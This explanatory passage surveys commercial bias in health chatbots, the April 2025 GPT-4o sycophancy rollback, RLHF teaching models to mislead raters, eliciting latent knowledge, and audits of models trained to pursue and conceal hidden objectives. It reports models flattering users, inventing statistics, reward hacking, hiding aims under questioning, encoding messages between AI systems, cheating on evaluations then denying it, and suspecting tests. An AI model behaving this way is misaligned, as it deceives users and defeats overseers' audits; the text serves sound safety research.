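On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used those models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. The results were worse because users left out symptoms and often failed to pick out the right condition when a model mentioned it among several others. Testing the model alone, as most medical benchmarks do, would have missed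 nearly all of these problems.

Models may also talk to patients and doctors differently. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health advice, counted how often models used brand names. When they recommended the antidepressant sertraline, 16.5% of answers to clinicians and 35.3% of answers to patients included the brand name Zoloft. For the antipsychotic aripiprazole (Abilify), the figures were 13.4% and 36.7%. There is a good innocent explanation, since patients are more likely to recognise a brand name and most answers that used it also gave the generic name. But patients still see the brand name more often, though they are less able than clinicians to judge whether the brand is worth its price.

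A chatbot can also steer patients after advising them. In *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, Wójcik, Domienik-Karłowicz and Rulkiewicz (2026) imagine two chatbots that give the same sound advice to see a clinician, but one also offers a one-click booking with an affiliated clinic and leaves the patient to search for any alternative. A reviewer who reads only the text of the advice would rate them equally. Wójcik and colleagues, who work for a private healthcare company in Poland, stress that they found no direct evidence of health chatbots favouring their owners' services. They also cite a study in which language models' answers were less commercially biased than internet search, so patients who switch to a search engine may see more advertising.

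### What medical certificates cover

Neither doctors nor patients can do all the checking, so a certificate would be useful if it covered the right things. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law exempts software that advises health professionals from this review if it meets several conditions. One is that professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

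There is a good argument that an assistant that cites its sources meets that condition. The law in effect makes the doctor's own judgement the safeguard, and that safeguard is weakest against the kind of bias Omar and colleagues found. A doctor can review the basis for prescribing the advertised drug, find it entirely sound, and never learn why the model recommended it over other drugs.

The exemption does not cover software that advises patients. But the FDA judges products largely by their intended use, and companies describe their chatbots as sources of information. OpenEvidence also states on its website that it does not provide medical advice, diagnosis or treatment. When the FDA does review a device, it checks whether the product is safe and effective for its stated purpose, not who pays the developer. The agency separately requires drug companies' advertisements to be truthful and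 to mention risks. Shryock notes that it is unclear how those rules apply when a model reads an ad and then makes a recommendation in its own words.

US federal standards require certified health records software to let doctors look up who funded an alert or certain predictive tools. In December 2025 the US health department proposed scrapping these disclosures.

European law is stricter about accuracy. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally counts as a medical device of at least medium risk, and an independent body must assess it before sale. The manufacturer chooses and pays that body. The EU's AI Act adds duties for such products on risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy, but these do not apply yet. The Act already bans AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, but only where this causes or is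 likely to cause significant harm, which a nudge from one suitable drug to another would hardly do.

Nobes and colleagues report that OpenEvidence withdrew from the EU and the UK on 27 April 2026, citing "mounting regulatory uncertainty" under the AI Act. Doctors there have lost a tool that many American doctors value, and nobody has found out whether it would have met the Act's requirements.

American hospitals also have a voluntary scheme. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most of them, and the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, published guidance on using AI responsibly and announced that a certification would follow. The guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, quality monitoring, safety incident reporting, risk and bias assessment, and staff training. Bias here mainly means that a tool works less well for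 some groups of patients. The scheme concerns how a hospital manages its AI, so a well-run hospital could satisfy it while using an assistant that favours a sponsor.

These rules mostly cover accuracy, safety and management, with very little on commercial influence. There is no technical barrier to adding it. Omar and colleagues recommend that developers and health systems test each assistant with and without promotional material and compare the recommendations. A tester needs about 240 answers in each condition to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a shift from 35% to 47.6%. A hospital that has built an assistant into its records system could run that many overnight, using cases in which its own specialists consider several drugs equally good. To test a product like OpenEvidence, the hospital would need the company's cooperation, because only the company can switch off the advertising.

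## Training on user approval: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, ChatGPT's answers became markedly more flattering, at least partly because OpenAI had begun to reward answers that users liked. No sponsor had paid for the change, and no prompt had instructed the model to flatter users. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, which means telling users what they approve of rather than what is true or useful.

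The update affected GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The model's compliments were harmless, but OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### What OpenAI changed, and what its tests showed

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations.

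Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company gave no weights or measurements, so outsiders cannot verify this explanation.

Before release, OpenAI tested the new model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch a model measured sycophancy. The safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. The users who had the update seemed to like it.

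Only the expert testers, employees who spend long sessions talking to each new model, had misgivings. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried more about tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged.

OpenAI launched the update because users in a trial liked it, despite a few people's unease. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a weak check because it measured much the same thing that the new reward signal had rewarded. If training pushes a model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up, a trial that counts thumbs-up will probably show an improvement.

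OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained about fawning replies. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. Users noticed the problem quickly because the flattery was crude. A smaller increase in flattery might have lasted much longer, since each user sees only their own conversations and OpenAI had not announced the update in advance.

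OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the user trial looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. Users can check whether the announcements appear, but not whether OpenAI would now block a launch over a tester's concerns despite a good trial.

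In a shorter account a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily and to let users choose among several default personalities. Both plans assume that people come to prefer the more honest assistant if they have time or a choice.

### How approval can reward a worse model

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose raters accept 90% of right answers, whichever model wrote them. Model A is right 60% of the time, and raters accept 30% of its wrong answers. Model B is right only 55% of the time but sounds more convincing, so raters accept 70% of its wrong answers. Their approval rates are:

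- Model A: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 66%
- Model B: 0.55 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.70 = 81%

Training on approval favours Model B, although it is wrong more often than Model A. Model A would have to be right 85% of the time to match Model B's approval rate. Approval of Model B's answers is also weaker evidence that they are right. About 82% of the answers that raters accept from Model A are right, compared with 61% of those they accept from Model B.

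The incentive gets worse as a model becomes more persuasive. If a model is right with probability *a*, and raters accept 90% of its right answers and a share *w* of its wrong ones, its approval rate is 0.9*a* + *w*(1 − *a*). One more percentage point of accuracy adds 0.9 − *w* points of approval, which is 0.6 for Model A and 0.2 for Model B. One more point of *w* adds 1 − *a*, which is 0.4 for Model A and 0.45 for Model B. Model A's approval therefore rises more when it is right more often than when its mistakes are more convincing, but the reverse is true for Model B. If raters accepted 90% of wrong answers, greater accuracy would not raise approval.

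Nobody has to want this outcome for training to produce it.

### An experiment with raters who wanted the truth

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training on human ratings, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), does this to real people. They compared each of two small models before and after RLHF. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve set problems.

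The researchers already knew which answers were right. They hired 35 people with reading experience, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes per question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
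|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, while the models barely got better at the tasks. In one of the reading experiments, the raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The trained model invented authoritative-sounding statistics and quotations, and it argued more consistently for wrong answers. The untrained model had sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, so raters could tell it was wrong. The programming model wrote tangled code that still passed the raters' own tests. One such program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones.

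Few people can read the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, in three minutes. But the time limit does not fully account for the result, because the ratings behind the first reading experiment came from people who had no time limit, and the model still learned to mislead. Users of a health assistant are no better placed, because extra time does not give them a medical education. The programming result calls for more caution because that model never trained on human ratings. It trained only on the two easiest official tests, which the researchers chose because they roughly predicted what raters would accept.

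When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the problem was what the training rewarded. Developers can do the same wherever the correct answer eventually becomes known, for instance by scoring a health assistant against the confirmed diagnosis instead of the patient's reaction. But the correct answer never becomes known for much of the advice in this field.

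### When users prefer the flattery

The raters in Wen's study wanted the right answer but missed the errors. A ChatGPT user may press thumbs-up just because they enjoy being agreed with, and checking the answer more carefully would not change that.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily 11 models from the GPT-4o period take the user's side. Across several kinds of request, the models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The forum's readers had no reason to flatter the writer, though their verdicts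 could be mistaken.

The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a less agreeable model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Nobody knows who was at fault in those conflicts, and people reported only what they intended to do. The effects were larger in two experiments in which participants imagined being someone whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI did not weaken these effects, so a label may not put users on their guard.

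In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reported that participants rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality. A developer that trained on those ratings would reward the model for sycophancy.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most of them discussed personal matters every other day with a model that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral or one that challenged them. Throughout, people with the agreeable model found the conversations more helpful and were more willing to act on the advice. They increasingly felt that the model understood them. They also became slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than users of the neutral model were (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much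 time with others.

These results cast doubt on both of OpenAI's plans. Three weeks of satisfaction ratings would still have favoured the agreeable model. When 500 other people tried all three models unlabelled and picked one to continue with, 54.6% chose the agreeable one, mainly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Those who wanted objective advice tended to pick the challenging one. A menu of personalities would help them, but most people would still choose the agreeable one.

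It is less certain that sycophantic answers harm users' judgement than that users prefer them. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral model did. In the imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic answers with answers that told people they were wrong, so part of the effect they found may come from the criticism rather than the flattery.

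Newer models have not become steadily less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gave Google's Gemini models average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for version 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0, where a higher score is worse. The rise was small, but version 3.0 was no better than 2.0.

Counting how often a model changes its answer when a user disagrees is a simple test of sycophancy, but it can mislead because a model asked the same thing twice may change its answer without any pressure. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) therefore runs each conversation twice and changes only the user's line, much like the paired tests for sponsorship. It covers 11 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Before each update of its own assistant, a business could similarly submit the same plans, some of them clearly bad, once as the user's own idea and once as a stranger's, and compare how often the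 assistant approves.

### The diamond in the vault

Such tests work only when somebody knows the right answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, examines what training produces when nobody does.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's many locks and devices, in combinations too complicated for the owner to follow. A prediction model predicts what the security camera will show after a possible sequence of actions. People say which predicted videos look good, and the system carries out the actions predicted to produce them.

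Some sequences end with the diamond safe on its pedestal. Others end with the diamond gone and a picture of it in front of the camera. The two videos look identical, so people approve of both. But the prediction model could foresee the second video only by working out that the picture would be there. In that sense it has the information the owner needs, and the difficulty is to get it out. (The authors call this latent knowledge.)

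The natural solution is to add a component, which the report calls a reporter, that reads the model's internal calculations and answers questions in words. Developers would train it on easy cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it stays accurate on hard ones.

Two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator reports what the model has inferred about the vault. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. If asked whether the diamond is still there, they would answer as follows.

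| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can answer correctly about the untouched diamond and the open theft, so the reporters receive the same reward in those cases. Their answers differ only when the picture is faked, and people would then reward the wrong answer. If the raters make mistakes in the training examples, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces those mistakes.

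A health assistant could have the same fault. Suppose its network has detected a sign in a patient's record that a drug is dangerous for them, and no doctor would notice it. A direct translator would warn the patient, but a human simulator would call the drug safe because a doctor would have said so.

### Proposed solutions and the objections to them

In Christiano and colleagues' approach, one side proposes a training method and the other looks for a conceivable situation in which the method would produce a human simulator. One such situation is enough to reject the method, so their objections show that a failure is possible, not that it is likely.

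The owner could install more cameras. That would help for a while, but the security system would still search for actions that look good on all of them, so the owner would have to keep adding more as it adapted.

Better training examples might help too. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the other observers and then reveal what happened. A reporter that imitated an ordinary observer would then get some answers wrong, but one that imitated an observer who checks for every trick a person could devise would get them all right. That reporter would still miss a trick that relied on physics no human understands. Developers could also use AI to improve the raters' own understanding, but teaching people everything the model has learned might cost far more than training the model.

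Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved part of this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, a training method that does not favour any of the models that perform equally well may produce one that imitates the evaluator instead of an honest one. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and they follow a learnable pattern, every sufficiently capable model will imitate the evaluator.

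Wen's raters, who were wrong at least 30% of the time from the start, came much closer to the second situation. But the proof concerns idealised models that perform perfectly under any change in their surroundings and describe the world in the same terms as their developers. Real models do neither, so the proof cannot be used to predict how often imitation will occur in practice. It shows that rewarding behaviour, however carefully, does not guarantee honesty.

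Developers might therefore prefer one reporter to the other because of how it works internally. Training could penalise complexity, which might favour the translator because it needs only a dictionary, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But if the prediction model describes the vault atom by atom, the dictionary's rule for finding "the diamond" could be more complicated than a model of a person watching a video. A penalty on computing time has a similar problem, although Christiano and colleagues consider it more promising.

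Training could also reward reporters that draw on earlier steps of the model's calculation, because a translator can answer as soon as the model has worked out that the thief took the diamond, whereas a simulator needs the finished video. But if a thief fakes the picture before deciding whether to steal, what the owner will believe is settled before the theft is, and the simulator can answer first.

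Developers could also compare answers across many similar cases. A reporter would start to look suspicious if it mentioned tampering only when people could have noticed it. But it could also learn to keep its false stories consistent. The paper does not treat this objection as conclusive.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. It paid out $274,000 and found a counterexample to each of the main approaches, according to its *ELK prize results*. One popular proposal rewarded a reporter if its answers helped a second AI with some task, on the theory that true information is more useful than a human's guess. The two systems could cheat by using a code. For example, if people cannot tell what is happening on the far side of the moon, the reporter can choose its answers about it to encode a message for the second AI.

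Another entry would penalise a reporter if its answers change sharply when the world has hardly changed. If a thief puts up the fake picture a little faster on each attempt, a simulator reports theft until the movement fits between two frames of the video, then suddenly reports that all is well, while a translator keeps reporting theft. The method fails if the model represents the world in something like sentences, where adding "not" makes a tiny change to the text but a large one to the meaning.

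Christiano estimated a perhaps 50% chance that a solution exists for even the worst case. Partial solutions could still be useful. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a model during training how capable its evaluator is, then asking it in use for the answer that an ideal evaluator would accept. The model would have to extrapolate to an evaluator not included in its training, and it might instead give the answer that a very thorough human would accept, as in the example of the vault with the trusted operator.

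Researchers can best test a method on real models when they already know what the model is hiding. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to use a fact, such as a secret word or the user's gender, while denying that they know it. Another model then tries to uncover the fact. A method that uncovers planted secrets may still miss faults that nobody planted. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity. The probe had been almost perfect at recognising bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on their own model, which had learned to mislead without anyone intending it.

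## Audits of a model with a planted objective

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, described an experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Some of them trained a model to pursue an aim its users would not want and to conceal it. Four teams who did not know the aim then tried to identify it. The researchers call this kind of investigation an alignment audit, which tries to establish whether a model that seems well behaved is pursuing something its developers did not intend.

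Unlike Practice Fusion's scheme, an aim that a model picks up in training isn't documented in emails, so auditors have to study the model and, if the developer allows it, its training text. The experimenters had planted the aim in this model themselves, so they could grade the auditors' answers.

### Planting the aim

Marks and colleagues wanted a model with an extreme form of the fault in the GPT-4o update, when training rewarded answers because users liked them. Reward models, which score answers in training, make mistakes, and the model was meant to do whatever it had learned that they score highly, even where this made the answer worse for the user. The researchers call this reward-model sycophancy. Such a model would not only repeat habits that earned high scores in training, but also adopt a new habit after reading that reward models score it highly.

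The researchers started from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and invented 52 errors in how reward models score answers. Reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate, even where it did not belong, and to Python code with variables named in the wrong style. They supposedly gave lower scores to answers that recommended seeing a doctor. A health assistant that exploited this last error could be dangerous, and the patient would notice only that the answer did not mention a doctor.

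Another language model wrote fake documents that treated the existence of these errors as established fact. The documents included paper abstracts, company memos and a food blog, and referred to a nonexistent Oxford study. The researchers continued Haiku's pretraining on these documents. Afterwards, Haiku could describe the errors but exploited them no more than before.

The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52 errors, first with sample answers and then with a simulated reward model that had those errors. They left the other five out of this training as a test. The model began to exploit those five too, which 47 learned habits alone would not explain.

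A further test used reward-model errors that did not appear in training. The researchers showed the model several news articles and asked about one of them. A different article reported a new weakness in reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that contain code blocks. The model often added an unnecessary code block to its answer. It was less likely to adopt such a habit when the article attributed the preference to another group, such as mathematicians. Versions that had not been trained on the fake documents did this much less.

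Marks and colleagues say that a model has an objective if its behaviour is consistent with pursuing that objective across many settings, including settings outside its training. Their model met this definition for the objective they planted.

At first the model sometimes explained its motive when asked. To stop this, the researchers made one of the 47 errors a supposed tendency of reward models to heavily penalise any answer admitting that such errors affect a model's behaviour. They also trained the model on questions designed to expose its aim.

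### Four teams and one model

The auditors had about a day to look for anything worrying. They then had up to two more days to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and to list other habits with the same cause. To succeed, a team had to attribute the habit to the supposed errors of reward models and identify more than 90% of those errors.

| Team | Access | What led to the answer | Elapsed hours | Total researcher-hours |
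|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Internal features | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Chats, prefilled answers, internal features | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled answers, keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find it | More than 14 | More than 70 |

Each team's time is measured up to its discovery of the fake documents, because the rest was easy after that. About 450 of the 4.5 million stretches of text in the training data, or one in 10,000, consisted of fake documents.

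Teams 1 and 2 were originally a single team. One member in New York found the documents in 90 minutes, while most of the others were still asleep in California, so the experimenters split the team. Luck may therefore explain much of the gap between 1.5 and 31 hours. The auditors also followed false leads. The model kept inserting the atomic numbers of chemical elements, because reward models supposedly gave higher scores to responses that included them, and some auditors searched these numbers for coded messages.

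### How the methods work

Team 3 relied on prefilling, in which the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The team began the answer as if it were the model's private note about what not to mention, and collected hundreds of continuations. Some named reward models, and others referred to the Oxford study. In a later test, 11% of continuations from one such opening mentioned reward models or training on human ratings, although the concealment training had included attacks of this kind.

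Investigators can also have the model write text other than the assistant's lines. The assistant's lines revealed information about the errors in 0.2% of conversations. When the model wrote the user's lines as well, those lines revealed it in 1.2% of conversations. When the model completed a third-person passage about the assistant, it did so in 11.4% of attempts. Even the 1.2% rate is useful to an investigator who can generate and read a thousand conversations, since about 12 of them would contain the information.

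Searching the training data is the simplest method if the auditor has some idea what to look for. A keyword search finds exact words. A semantic search converts the query and every document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then ranks the documents by how close their numbers are to the query's. Semantic search can therefore find a document about odd recipes even if the document doesn't contain the auditor's words.

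As a model processes text, it produces thousands of numbers, called activations, for each word or part of a word. A single activation rarely corresponds to one idea, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a very large set. Each feature tends to respond to a recognisable theme, which researchers identify by looking up the training texts that activate it most.

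The auditor who finished in 90 minutes gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the features active at its end. After inspecting almost 200, the auditor found one that responded most strongly to the fake documents.

The researchers later used the same sentence as a query in a semantic search, which had no access to the model, and a fake document came 20th in the results. The winning feature may therefore have only matched one text about badly behaved AI with another. If so, the result is weaker evidence for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, than it first seemed.

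Features still had an advantage over semantic search when the auditor started from the model's behaviour. A conversation in which the assistant adds chocolate to a recipe need not mention AI. Semantic search usually failed on such examples, but the relevant features could be active there. One feature was active on 96% of the markers that open the assistant's turn, which suggests a link to how the model represents its own role. An auditor of commercial advice would need this kind of help, because a biased recommendation does not mention a commission. Marks and colleagues conclude that interpretability can help in principle, but that more blind trials are needed to show how much it helps in practice.

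### What conversation alone can reveal

Team 4, made up of researchers from outside Anthropic, spent more than 70 hours on the problem and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. They came close at times, noticing for instance that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. But they could not rule out that somebody had simply trained the model to show each behaviour. The training conversations could have ruled this out, because they contained no examples of several of the behaviours.

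The closest comparison is with Team 3, which in practice also studied the model only by questioning it, but could then search the training data. One team of each kind is a tiny sample, and the teams differed in size and background. The auditors could in principle have succeeded by conversation alone, since the model would list all 52 errors if asked directly about the Oxford study, but they would have had to know that the study existed.

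An ordinary user is in a weaker position than Team 4. Most chat products don't let users write the beginning of the assistant's answer, and they won't spend 70 hours questioning it about a hotel. If they ask whether it favours anyone, a denial is very weak evidence that it doesn't. A business that licenses a model through an API has roughly the access that Team 4 had. It may learn more by having somebody search the training data than by questioning the model for another week.

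### A copy that was harder to question

Anthropic did not release the model from the audit. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt it from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and published the result so that others could practise on it (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). They used the same fake documents but simplified the later training by having the model learn from pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. Their model also exploited errors that they had left out of this later training.

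Questioning worked much less well on the copy trained to conceal its objective. An automated interrogator almost never got the copy to admit the objective, even when the interrogator could prefill answers or already knew what the objective was. Making the model write the user's lines or complete a passage about the assistant had worked on the original but failed on the copy.

The researchers found a feature inside the model that was active when the model exploited an error, for example by adding a country's population in brackets or recommending a film. It also responded to the fake documents about the Oxford study. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder that somebody else had trained on the original Llama, so an auditor might not need to train one for each new model. But in the original Llama the feature responded mainly to technical text, including chemistry, so an auditor who didn't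 already know the planted objective might have ignored it. No human team audited the altered copy of Llama, so nobody knows whether the feature would have helped.

### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

Human auditors can investigate a model with a planted objective only once, because afterwards they know the objective. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator instead. They built 56 models from the same Llama model, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, by combining two ways of teaching the behaviour with two kinds of concealment training. Some of the behaviours would matter in an adviser, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, steering conversations so that users become emotionally attached, or engaging in subtle self-promotion.

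The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and write the model's system prompt, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right, which is a generous standard. It did 16 runs on each model with each set of tools.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, writing the user's lines or completing plain text, with the investigator's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
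| Completing plain text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's lines, with many prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with many prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The same three techniques worked very well or not at all, depending on who wrote the prompts. Left to itself, the investigator did not try text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. When it prefilled answers, it often chose words that the model would probably have produced anyway.

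Steering the models towards honesty hindered the audit. The researchers steered them by adding numbers derived from the difference between honest and dishonest answers to their activations. The steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted effort on those.

Tools that read a model's internals raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker concealment training. With the stronger concealment training, the investigator did slightly worse with the tools than without. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped a lot with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation when users raised specific laws. The investigator detected this behaviour in one of 16 attempts by chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder.

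Good evidence did not always lead to the right conclusion. For a model that cheated to pass software tests, the autoencoder identified features related to the input and output formats of programming contests. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

Another hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. Chatting rarely revealed it, because the investigator had no reason to claim to work there. When a tool made the model write the user's lines, the model kept producing users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated staff of different AI companies, much as a paired test compares the treatment of rich and poor customers. An auditor of a commercial assistant could use the same method to learn which customers to imitate.

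How the models had learned their behaviour mattered as much as the tools. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had weaker concealment training. It succeeded in 22.2% of attempts on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger concealment training. On that group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

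### Training a model to report its aim

Developers could also make interrogation more useful by training models to answer honestly. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 this way, using 385 school-level questions. Each question appeared twice in the training data, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. In both cases, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model had to reply honestly.

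The researchers tested the retrained model on long tasks in which the system prompt contained a secret objective and an order not to disclose it. In one task, the assistant had to arrange travel for conference visitors and secretly book only American Airlines flights, although these were far more expensive. Ordinary GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective. The retrained model almost always admitted to one, and claimed to have one in at most 1% of cases where it had none. Its F1 score was 0.98, where 1 means an investigator catches every case without a false alarm and 0 means they catch none.

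It was harder to get the model to say what the objective was. The researchers divided each objective into three details, and follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of them, depending on the task. In three of the four tasks, giving the model an innocent cover story did not reduce the share recovered. The retrained model could still carry out the secret objective just as well, so the training would help only if somebody asked about the objective.

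The training worked best when the model learned to produce the false answers itself. It had far less effect when the model learned to admit errors that the researchers had written for it. Whether an admission matched the model's usual answer also mattered more than whether it was true. Training a model to disown answers it otherwise gives consistently may teach it to say what developers want to hear.

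The method makes the model less obedient to operators. When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, the retrained model followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72%. This may explain some of its candour, though Li and colleagues doubt that it is the main cause. A travel site with a secret sales target would be unlikely to ask for this training, so the developer would have to provide it.

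All the objectives in this experiment were in the system prompt, where anyone with access could have read them. Li and colleagues warn that a model may be unable to describe an aim it learned from examples. That could be true of the models that recommended expensive flights to wealthier users. Without special training, models do not reliably report even what they have just done. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) caught five leading models cheating in cybersecurity tests, and the models admitted it less than half the time when asked, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

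### Is a planted aim easier to find?

An aim that arises by accident may well be harder to find than a planted one. The fake documents stated the planted aim, and all three successful teams succeeded by finding them. A real model's training data may contain no explanation of what is wrong with the model. When a reader of the blog post by Marks and colleagues suggested that much of the approach might fail if the aim arose in reinforcement learning, Marks agreed that the documents were plausibly quite important. The documents gave the model words to describe its aim. The model even revealed information about the errors in its unprompted writing, in 2.4% of samples, which Marks considers an artefact of the way they trained it.

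The documents also had a recognisable style, reused the same fictional names and were next to each other in the data. Team 3 came across one by searching for "Carlos Mendoza", a name the model had used in an unrelated answer. And the auditors knew there was something to find, whereas an auditor who finds nothing in a real model can't tell whether to keep looking.

The AuditBench results suggest the same. Models that had learned a behaviour from example conversations, without documents describing it, were harder to audit, and models with accidental aims are presumably more like these. Even these models may be easier to audit than ones with accidental aims, because brief training on a narrow subject leaves traces that researchers can read. For example, Wen and colleagues' probe worked on a planted fault but not on one that arose in training.

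Planted aims may instead be harder to find than accidental ones. Developers do not normally train a model to hide its motives under questioning, and models with planted aims often admitted them before concealment training. ChatGPT users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days. Priyanshu and colleagues discovered that models charged richer travellers more by varying only the customer, without access to weights or training data. Other accidental faults might be as easy to find for anyone who tries the right comparison.

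This second argument is convincing for faults that show up in ordinary conversations, but weaker for rare behaviour or for aims that a model cannot describe. Ordinary training might also teach some concealment, if raters mark down assistants that talk about their own flaws. The success rates in these experiments are therefore poor estimates of the chance of catching a real hidden aim. They are more useful for comparing methods, although the AuditBench ranking changed with the kind of model audited.

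### When a model suspects a test

An audit also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would with a customer. But recent models often recognise when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, and its sister model Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

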